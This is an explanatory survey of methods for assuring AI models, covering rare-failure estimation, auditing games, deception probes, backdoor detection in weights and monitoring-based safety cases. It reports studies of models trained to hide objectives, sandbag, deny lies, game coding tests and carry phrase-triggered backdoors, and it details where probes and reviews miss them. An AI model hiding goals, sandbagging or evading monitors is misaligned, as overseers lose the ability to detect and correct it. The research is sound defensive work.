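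Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the model outputs the token exactly when its input starts with a word that has a probability of one in a million. If half of the sampled inputs start with that word, the event occurs half the time, and counting each occurrence as two millionths gives the correct average of one in a million. The difficulty is finding inputs that cause the event. One method estimates separately how much each input token promotes the event, and the other changes one token at a time in a guided random walk.

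Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, estimates the probability of a rare token from ordinary random inputs, without searching for inputs that produce it. It records the model's final activation on each input and splits it into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 real activations produce 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that lead to the rare token. The method assumes that the uncorrelated parts are independent, which need not be true. Similarly, three AI models whose errors are uncorrelated in pairs can all fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

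Both importance sampling methods scored better than the decomposition, and all three beat plain sampling. A simple method that fitted a normal curve barely beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still more interested in methods like the decomposition, because importance sampling fails whenever the triggering input is too hard to find. Their example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A model with a secret trigger phrase could present the same difficulty.

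The scores somewhat overstated the methods' accuracy. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an assessor would not have those probabilities. They repeated the comparison on the same models without the adjustment and found that, for the rarest events, importance sampling often returned zero and the decomposition gave estimates that were too high.

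Parulekar and Liu add a method that approaches the event in stages. It finds the level that the top fraction of a set of activations reaches, generates new activations above that level, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The new activations come from a fitted distribution, not from the model's real inputs, and some estimates were far too low because that distribution fit poorly at the extremes. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate on average or tied for most accurate. The decomposition does better if underestimates count much more, because it tends to overestimate. A safety case would need that heavier weight on underestimates, as well as a limit on how wrong an estimate can be, which none of these methods provides.

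### Estimates from the weights alone

In later work, ARC tries to avoid running the model. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, consider plain stacks of neurons with random, untrained weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes it. An exact description would soon become unmanageable, so the algorithm keeps only the mean, the variance and some further numbers, called cumulants, that describe the distribution's shape. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes the general pattern as alternating between an exact step and a simplifying one.

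To reach an error of about ε on a network with layers n neurons wide, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the algorithm it introduces needs about n/ε² operations in total, n times fewer. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations, although it often took longer on hardware because nobody had optimised it.

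The results for rare events matter most for assurance. Sampling with N runs reveals almost nothing about probabilities well below 1/N. With about the same number of operations, the algorithm's estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true value for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N. At that ratio, the computation needed for a million tests would be enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁸.

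This departs from the arithmetic of testing, but only for untrained networks. The algorithm works because activations in a random network stay close to a normal distribution. Training creates specific departures from that distribution, and the algorithm would have to know which ones to track. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC on random networks, calls the extension to trained ones "remarkably hard". Winer (2026) describes a hoped-for approach in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would watch the structure appear during training, give it to the estimator as advice, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure without having seen a sample in which the model fails. They would then train the model to lower that estimate.

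The programme rests on a conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle, that for any computation on random inputs, some estimator that works from the computation's structure does at least as well as sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports on a stronger version, in which such an estimator always does better than sampling by a logarithmic factor. The stronger version holds for several kinds of problem, including estimating the share of inputs that satisfy a random logic formula, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the original conjecture. But an estimator that only matched sampling would still be subject to the limit on testing, so any large gain has to come from the structure of the particular network.

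### What a proof needs before it can start

Even a perfect estimator would need a distribution of inputs. To deal with models that behave well only in tests, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution D wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. As with operating records, if no input is more than w times as common in use as it is in D, the probability of failure in use is at most w times the probability under D. If w is a million, showing that the probability of failure in use is at most 0.001 requires showing that it is at most 10⁻⁹ under D, which is why estimates of tiny probabilities would be so valuable. But w can easily be much larger. If D draws 30 tokens at random from the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, each possible text has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹, and the bound is useless for almost any real prompt. A useful D has to resemble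 real use fairly closely, so someone still has to estimate the operational profile.

The property also needs an exact definition. The scheme in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) includes a detector that decides whether an output is catastrophic. Wu and Hilton propose, for example, to define "writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs. An estimate would then show how often GPT-4 reports a bug, and code whose bugs GPT-4 overlooks would count as bug-free. Training a model to lower the estimate could favour bugs that GPT-4 overlooks.

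Max-of-K is easy to specify for a proof because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is the largest. The tank's camera network must close the valve whenever the liquid in the tank is above the mark, but a proof from the weights can only cover the numbers in a picture. To state this requirement for the proof, someone would have to define exactly which pictures show a tank that is too full, and the engineers trained a network because they could not write that definition.

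## Experiments on finding planted faults by inspecting a model's internals

Searching a network for a hidden fault doesn't require the exact definition that a proof needs, because the searcher only has to recognise the fault when they see it. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. It is good evidence that there is no fault only if the method would probably have found one. An assessor therefore needs to know the method's miss rate, which is the share of faulty models or faulty outputs that it fails to flag.

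Researchers measure miss rates by planting faults, much as engineers can check a test oracle by running a deliberately broken program. They train a harmful or odd property into a model, which is then often called a "model organism", and have people or programs look for the property without being told what it is. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, a method would have to find 59 out of 59 planted faults, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests.

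### Teams searching for a hidden objective

In the best-known experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue whatever its reward model (the program that scores answers during training) would rate highly, and to deny doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams of people then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it.

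The game does not show how much the features that teams read with sparse autoencoders contributed on their own to the teams' success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) points to these features, but sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game. Seth and Sankarapu write that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the data. But the teams with those tools also had the training data, which may well give a planted objective away.

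Three successes in four attempts also give only a very imprecise estimate of the miss rate. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. All four attempts were on the same model, so they measure how much results vary between teams, not between faults.

A later game included harmless models, so the searchers could also raise false alarms. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models. Two "sandbagged", meaning they scored below their real ability on some tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits. A blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying probes. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. It therefore classified one model of the five correctly, while tossing a coin for each would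 have averaged 2.5.

The probes pointed to one of the real sandbaggers on many tests, but they also reacted to the harmless models' behavior, and the blue team had no good way to tell which signals to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, the team got two out of five right.

Retraining was much better at restoring sandbagging models' performance than at identifying them. Training on a single correct worked example from the relevant test restored their full performance every time, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, counting a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. Their red team was also trying to fool the blue team, so the experiment resembles sabotage by a malicious developer more than a fault that arises accidentally in training.

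### An automated auditor and 56 models

A person cannot usefully search the same model for a planted fault twice, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 faulty versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, planted in one of four ways. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every version 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

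| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A second copy of the model with its activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

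None of the three best tools inspects the model's internals, and even the best one missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. Shifting the models towards honesty made the audits worse because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, which the auditor then investigated.

Tools that read or change a model's internals helped only with the easiest group of models, which had learned their planted behaviours from documents describing those behaviours. In that group, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. In the models with the most effective training against confessing, they lowered success by about 3.5 percentage points. Success averaged over all tools ranged from 51.3% in the easiest group to 22.2% in the hardest. A miss rate therefore depends on both the tool and how the fault was planted, so it can't simply be applied to a model with a different history.

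Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group. The one good result was on a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, where they raised the auditor's success from one run in 16 to eight, but two of the outside tools reached 15. Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from autoencoders that they left them out of their main results. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and one in which they failed to beat random baselines. The main evidence for autoencoders is now the game by Marks and colleagues, along with some promising signs from an analysis that Taylor and colleagues did after their game, when the answers were already known.

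Some of these failures were due to the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code designed only to pass the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the same evidence.

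### Probes for deception

An auditor searches a whole model for an unknown fault. A probe has a narrower job, which is to score a single answer for signs of deception. Researchers at Apollo Research set the pattern in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how to train a probe of this kind:

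1. Take simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Put each statement into the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Record the activations at one layer as the model processes the statement. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot learn whether the statement is true.
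4. Fit a weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two conditions.

The researchers judge a new answer by averaging the score over its tokens and comparing the average with a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers exceed it.

According to Seth and Sankarapu, the detectors in published experiments caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scenarios included a model that conceals insider trading, one that deliberately underperforms in safety tests, and one that plays deceptive roles. The datasets were small, often with only a few hundred examples.

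One of these figures has since changed. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match the published result only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the harmless answers, so long answers counted for more than short ones. The method as described averages the scores within each answer first. With that correction, the share of deceptive answers that the same probe caught in the same role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

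AUROC hides this kind of problem. Suppose every deceptive answer scores higher than 98% of honest answers but lower than the other 2%. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the detector catches nothing. A probe for false statements came close to this in *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools. It had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. (The probe used activations from another model reading transcripts of Google's Gemini, so this was not quite an inspection of the model that made the statements.) An AUROC is nearly useless in an assurance argument without the miss rate at a usable threshold.

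### New settings and newer models

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and found an average AUROC of 0.689. On one dataset, where the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

Cooney and colleagues compared lie detection in two situations. In one, they instructed 31 models of very different sizes to lie, and detection generally improved as the models became more capable. In the other, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly judged honest. Guessing gives 0.5.

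| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that Apollo's probe caught about 5% of the lies.

The drop has more than one cause. When the researchers used an instruction to produce the same secret about gender, Apollo's probe still performed at chance, so it does not transfer to that style of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 with the instruction, which suggests that training had changed whatever that probe detects. An AI judge that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates its accuracy because the researchers had kept only answers whose reasoning showed visible signs of the hidden belief.

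Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that such detectors could be useful as one auditing tool among several, even with moderate accuracy. But a safety case might need a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%", and they conclude that current methods cannot support such a claim.

### Wording or intent

False alarms show what a probe has learned to detect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Apollo's probes on honest text that resembled deception. The model spoke sarcastically, played a game of giving only wrong answers, answered as a medieval peasant, or translated a deceptive line that somebody else had written. The probes often flagged these answers as deceptive, so they seem to respond to falsehood or to talk of deception, whether or not anyone is trying to mislead.

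Apollo's researchers acknowledged that their probes might detect the topic of deception, but Natarajan and colleagues argue that these probes capture intent. Their evidence is that, across 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. But this result is equally consistent with probes that have learned the style of their instructions, so it does not resolve the doubts raised by the stress tests.

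A company that wants to know when its customer-service model states falsehoods may not need a monitor that distinguishes deception from other false statements. An assessor who wants to rule out a hidden objective does need that distinction, because a probe that flags sarcasm and translation may miss a model misleading people in a plain, helpful tone.

### Larger probes and more data

The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI (2026). They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. They trained larger probes, some of which read many tokens and six layers at once. After each answer or action, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "Yes" with its score for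 "No".

One test used 700 runs in which agents either did an ordinary task or also pursued a secret one. The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe for one large model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the monitor did. The researchers set the threshold for that rate using the test data, which somewhat favours every detector. Even at that rate, a record of a thousand harmless actions would produce about ten false alarms.

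Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the kind of model on which probes had failed a few months earlier. They took seven of Cooney and colleagues' trained models, added one of their own, and asked each about its hidden goal and about goals it did not have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The median was about 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the better detectors in the earlier study. Performance on the agents' secret tasks was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data, so the earlier failures are stronger evidence against small probes than against probes in general.

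Reading the internals may not have been necessary, though. Measuring how likely each model was to admit the lie when asked did as well as the probe on the hidden goals, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908. This measurement uses only the probabilities of the model's possible replies.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these miss rates are for planted faults, usually created by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this training leaves traces in the model's activations. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's on the first few words of unrelated text. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", even though the text wasn't about food.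 Across 33 altered models, an AI auditor given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces. A method that finds faults in narrowly trained models may therefore be relying on traces that a natural fault would not leave.

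Planting can also make faults too hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models from an earlier study and found that the training used to plant hidden rules had damaged their general abilities. Some could no longer give an auditor any reason for a decision. The researchers then planted the same rules with a gentler method. A simple tool that translates activations into words recovered the rules better in models that regained more of their general ability.

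Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until each version showed its quirk about equally often. The 61 resulting models differed greatly in how easily the quirk could be read from their internals, and no training method consistently made quirks easiest to read across quirks, tools and base models. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original training data, often made it hardest to read. The models were very small, with about a billion parameters, but the finding makes it hard to defend any single miss rate as the right one for a natural fault.

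The planted "lies" may also not be lies. A model trained to say the sky is green may now believe it, or may just repeat it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, draw a comparison with animals. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any thought of what its owner will believe, whereas a poker player bluffs to change an opponent's mind. The second kind of deception is the dangerous one in AI, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have no examples of it that they can label with confidence.

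Trying to fix this creates another bias. To verify that a model is lying, a researcher needs some way to detect that it believes something else. The miss rate is measured only on verified lies, so it leaves out any that no method can detect.

Planted faults are still useful because without them researchers would have hardly any known answers to check a method against. Some also generalize beyond the cases used to train them. The objective that Marks and colleagues planted extended to biases that were not in the training used to plant it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on a fault that no safety researcher planted, the false statements that models developed in China make about politically sensitive subjects. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test was easier because it included only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or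 clearly deceptive, but it is the best evidence so far that probes can work on a fault from a developer's own training.

### From known faults to unknown ones

A probe can detect deception reliably when the assessor knows which kind to look for. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The general probe averaged 0.689, and picking the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results raised that average to only 0.797. They conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception they fear and train a probe for each. That is sensible advice for monitoring, but the claim that a model has no hidden objective covers faults that nobody has listed.

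The FAR.AI results are the main counterevidence. The FAR.AI probes were trained almost entirely on statements that contradict the conversation or well-known facts, yet they also worked on hidden goals, where the conversation contains no clue. However, the researchers knew each model's goal and asked about it by name. Someone who didn't know the goal would have to guess, and asking about a thousand possible goals at a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms.

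A probe's results also depend on what the model represents as false at the time. The weakest score, 0.63, came from a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, and the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behave normally with everyone else. The probe detected 94% of the model's denials of this goal when a business customer asked about it, but 2% when a user of the free version did.

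## How internal evidence would change the argument

Suppose an assessor learns that a probe catches 94% of one model's lies. That does not settle whether the model is fit for service, because the figure still has to enter an argument somewhere. It could do so in four places:

- **The prior.** A clean inspection could raise the assessor's belief, before any tests, that the model has no hidden fault.
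- **The tests.** Readings of internal activity could show whether the model behaved in tests as it would in use.
- **The coverage.** An account of how the model works could group inputs that it handles alike, so that one test stands for many.
- **Operation.** A monitor could read the model's activity while it works and stop a failure before it does harm.

All four require access to the weights or the activations. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found that the most demanding safety claims in them presuppose such access, while outside verifiers can usually observe only behaviour. They propose adding probes, interventions on activations and comparisons of the model before and after training to the voluntary access that developers already give outside testers. Until then, a developer can make these arguments about its own model, but few others can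 check them.

### What a clean inspection is worth

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance, x = 0.1, that a model has a fault that never shows in tests, such as an objective it conceals whenever it recognises a test. Passing more tests leaves x at 0.1, but an inspection of the internals can come out differently for a faulty model and a sound one. If it misses a share m of faulty models and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, then

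P(fault, given a clean inspection) = xm / (xm + (1 − x)(1 − f)).

If the inspection misses 5% of faulty models (m = 0.05) and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones (f = 0.01), one clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 0.56%, about an eighteenth of what it was. No number of tests could lower it that far. If the inspection flags the model instead, the chance of a fault rises to 91%.

This works only if the assessor can defend x and m, and if the model's training has not taught it to evade the inspection. The false-alarm rate barely affects a clean result. Even if the inspection flagged a third of all sound models, the answer would be only about 0.008.

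The result is the probability that a fault exists, not the probability of failure on demand. But in the worst case a hidden fault causes a failure on the first real demand, so an assessor who still sees a 0.0056 probability of a fault cannot yet claim that the probability of failure on the next demand is below 0.001.

### The statistical limit returns

The calculation treats m as known, but in practice it is estimated from experiments with planted faults. Suppose a method has found 30 out of 30 planted faults. The formula for failure-free tests gives a 95% upper bound on its miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. Using that bound for m raises the doubt after a clean inspection to about 0.0106. The table keeps x at 0.1 and f at 0.01.

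| Planted faults, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Doubt left by a clean inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.0106 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 0.0055 |
| 335 | 0.89% | 0.0010 |
| 3,400 | 0.088% | 0.0001 |

The bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, just as it was for a pfd after n clean demands. The prior odds of a fault, one to nine in this example, reduce the number of planted faults the assessor needs, but each further tenfold reduction in doubt still takes ten times as many. An assessor who starts with no idea of the miss rate and applies the rule of succession needs about 1,120 planted faults for a doubt of 0.0001, which is easier but the same kind of task. With internal evidence, the statistical limit depends on the number of faulty models instead of the number of demands.

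The planted faults also have to resemble the real one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the real fault is of a kind that the experiments left out and the inspection always misses. The overall miss rate then cannot fall below 5%, and the doubt stays at 0.0056 or more even after a million successes. To reach 0.0001, the assessor would have to put that chance below about 0.0009. Planting more faults of the kinds already tested provides no evidence about it.

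A second inspection by a different method could lower the doubt further. If two methods each miss 5% of faults independently, a clean result from both leaves a doubt of about 0.0003. If each method also misses half of the faults that the other misses, the doubt is 0.0028. Two methods that both read activations may well miss the same faults, just as separately written programs share mistakes.

### The same sum with measured rates

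A recent experiment provides real numbers for the calculation. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, considers a team that receives an altered version of a model it trusts. The altered version may contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. Here the phrase makes the model write code that sends its web requests to a different host. A fixed script compares the weights before and after the change and lists, on one page, the words and word pieces that the change affects most. It runs no text through either model. A language model then reads the page and a short statement of what the supplier was supposed to change, and decides whether the update does anything else that matters for security.

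This reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. With x still at 0.1, a clean review lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 1.7%, or to 2.9% if the miss rate is at its 95% upper bound of about 26%. A flag raises the chance to 81%. This is useful for a single page of text, but these rates apply to one kind of backdoor in a very small model (270 million parameters), and the results were different in other cases.

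| Planted backdoor | Found |
|---|---|
| Redirect to the domain used in designing the page | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a domain not used in designing it | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| An added request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Backdoor in an adapter, a small set of added weights | 0 of 48 |

An attacker who knew the method would choose from the bottom of the table, where a clean review leaves the 10% doubt unchanged. Bulut trained 1,520 altered models for this one study, so planting 3,400 faults is feasible for small models. Drawing those faults from the population that matters is the larger obstacle, because nobody knows how to do it.

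The sound models in such an experiment have to be representative too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a score that detected every backdoor in the study, but its false-alarm rate was measured on clean models all trained with the same recipe. When the researchers tried six clean models from a wider range, the score flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Once they corrected for the size of the weight change, the score flagged none of the six, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

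Inspection also has to catch something that simpler methods miss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists beating black-box baselines as a current aim of interpretability research, and Bulut's method did not do so. A simple check involved running both versions of the model on six ordinary tasks and listing the words that the update had made more likely. With that list, the same reviewer found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The difference between this check and Bulut's method could be chance for full models but not for adapters.

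### Correcting for tests that the model recognises

If an assessor knew the share *a* of tests that a model recognises as tests, they could correct for them by dividing the bound on the pfd by 1 − *a*. Internal readings might supply that share. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in about 29% of one model's test transcripts. If that were the true share, 4,603 clean tests would support a pfd below 0.0014 instead of 0.001. If the readings missed half of the cases, the true share would be about 58% and the bound would be 0.0024.

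This use of internal evidence therefore tolerates much more measurement error than the search for hidden faults does. A crude measurement of *a* may be good enough unless the model recognises nearly every test. At *a* = 0.99 the bound is 0.1, and a small error in *a* changes it greatly. The correction also assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise like real use. That is doubtful, because the tests that give a model the chance to do serious harm are probably the easiest to recognise, so an assessor would want a separate value of *a* for them.

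Researchers can also try to remove the model's awareness that it is being tested. They use a method called steering, in which they find a direction in the model's activations that goes with recognising a test, subtract it while the model runs, and repeat the tests. Developers have tried this on commercial models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, where simple steering did better than more complicated methods.

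Steering can support a safety case only if it removes the model's belief that it is being tested, not just the expression of that belief, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Neither is easy to show. When steering makes a model cooperate more with misuse, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, it may have revealed the model's ordinary behaviour or damaged its caution. Steering the model equally hard in unrelated directions would help to distinguish these explanations. The results so far do not bound the failure rate.

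### Letting one test stand for many

Software lacks the continuity that lets one test of a beam cover many loads, but an account of a network's workings might provide a substitute. Suppose engineers sort the inputs into groups and test one input from each. Let h be the largest share of any group, weighted by how often the inputs occur in use, on which the outcome could differ from that of the tested input. Let u be the share of real inputs that fit no group. If every test succeeds,

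pfd ≤ h + u.

With 2,000 groups, h = 0.0005 and u = 0.0003, 2,000 tests establish a pfd of at most 0.0008. Random testing would need about 5,800 tests to establish the same bound at 99% confidence. For a system like an operating system, where input sequences rarely repeat, grouping might be the only way to use an operating record as evidence.

If engineers estimate h by sampling further inputs from the groups and checking that the outcomes match, they need about 9,200 matches to show with 99% confidence that an average group's mismatch is below 0.0005. That is more work than testing the original claim, so grouping saves work only if engineers can get h from the weights rather than from more samples.

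Gross and colleagues did this with proofs for tiny networks, but nobody has done it for a language model. A backdoor shows why similar internal activity is not enough to treat two requests as equivalent. The model may process both almost identically, except for a few neurons that respond to the secret phrase in one of them. Engineers who grouped requests by the model's overall activity would put both in the same group, test the harmless one and count the other as safe.

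### Watching the model at work

A monitor does not have to prove anything about the model in advance. Harm requires the model to fail and the monitor to miss the failure, so

P(harm on a demand) = pfd × P(monitor misses, given a failure).

If tests support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.001 and the monitor misses 5% of failures, the chance of harm on each demand is below 0.00005. The 5% has to hold for the failures that occur in use, which may be ones that appeared in neither the tests nor the training examples. The alarm also has to come before the damage, and someone has to be able to deal with false alarms.

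Researchers have tried probes as monitors on recorded runs of agents, with good results on several kinds of deception. A complete safety argument built on monitoring is still hypothetical. The best-known attempt is by Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or by acting on their own. The sketch does not represent company policy. Its interpretability part runs as follows:

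1. Use sparse autoencoders or a similar method to separate the model's activations into features.
2. Identify "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and features of medium concern, which matter only in some contexts.
3. Watch these features in use. If those of high concern activate more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
4. Steer features to find out whether the model's behaviour depends on believing that it is in a test.
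5. Have a red team build misaligned models and see whether any of them can do harm without the method noticing.

The argument therefore depends on all three of a monitor, a correction for recognised tests, and planted faults. It also requires that the model cannot hide from the monitor. Grosse rules out training on the monitored features, since that could teach the model to avoid them, and considers it implausible that a model could work out how to alter its own activations without such training. According to a note in the sketch, a real safety case would have to justify this claim, and it is unclear how. In *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a discussion of the sketches, one reader proposed asking models for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as little as possible, to see whether larger models do better.

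Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who led Apollo Research's work on deception probes, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern in the first place. By the sketch's own rule, they hardly ever activate in ordinary use. But methods like sparse autoencoders learn only features that activate on some of the texts they see. Researchers would have to find the features elsewhere, and Goldowsky-Dill went through the options:

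- They could look in an earlier version of the model, before its safety training, and hope that the same features carry over.
- They could have the model read accounts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, although reading about a plan may not activate the same features as making one.
- They could instruct the model to behave badly, but a model that is safe enough to release should refuse to do anything catastrophic.
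- They could disturb its activations until it misbehaves, without knowing whether the features they find would appear in natural misbehaviour.

Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could collect enough evidence to make it likely that the features carry over, but doubted they could collect enough to be very confident. Features of medium concern are easier to find, because researchers can study harmless lies, such as those a model may tell when it plays a dishonest car salesman. The reply conceded that finding features of high concern was an open problem, and suggested looking for combinations, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan without any sign that the model attributes the intent to a fictional character.

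The objection is strong, especially against step 3. The monitor would raise no alarms if the model were safe, but also if the model were dangerous and the monitor tracked the wrong features, so a year without alarms in service cannot validate it. Training a probe on examples of harmful behaviour avoids the search for features, but someone still has to supply the examples, which again raises the question of whether they resemble real harmful behaviour.

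### How low the miss rate could go

The most prominent case for relying on internal evidence is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei argues that behaviour is poor evidence of deception, and compares relying on it to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. The long-term aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it alongside other methods, as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. In 2025, Amodei bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027.

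Detecting "most" faults is a modest standard for a safety argument. If a method that detects half of all faults finds none, a 10% doubt falls to about 5%. Anthropic may have meant much more than half, but even the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits failed in 42% of runs.

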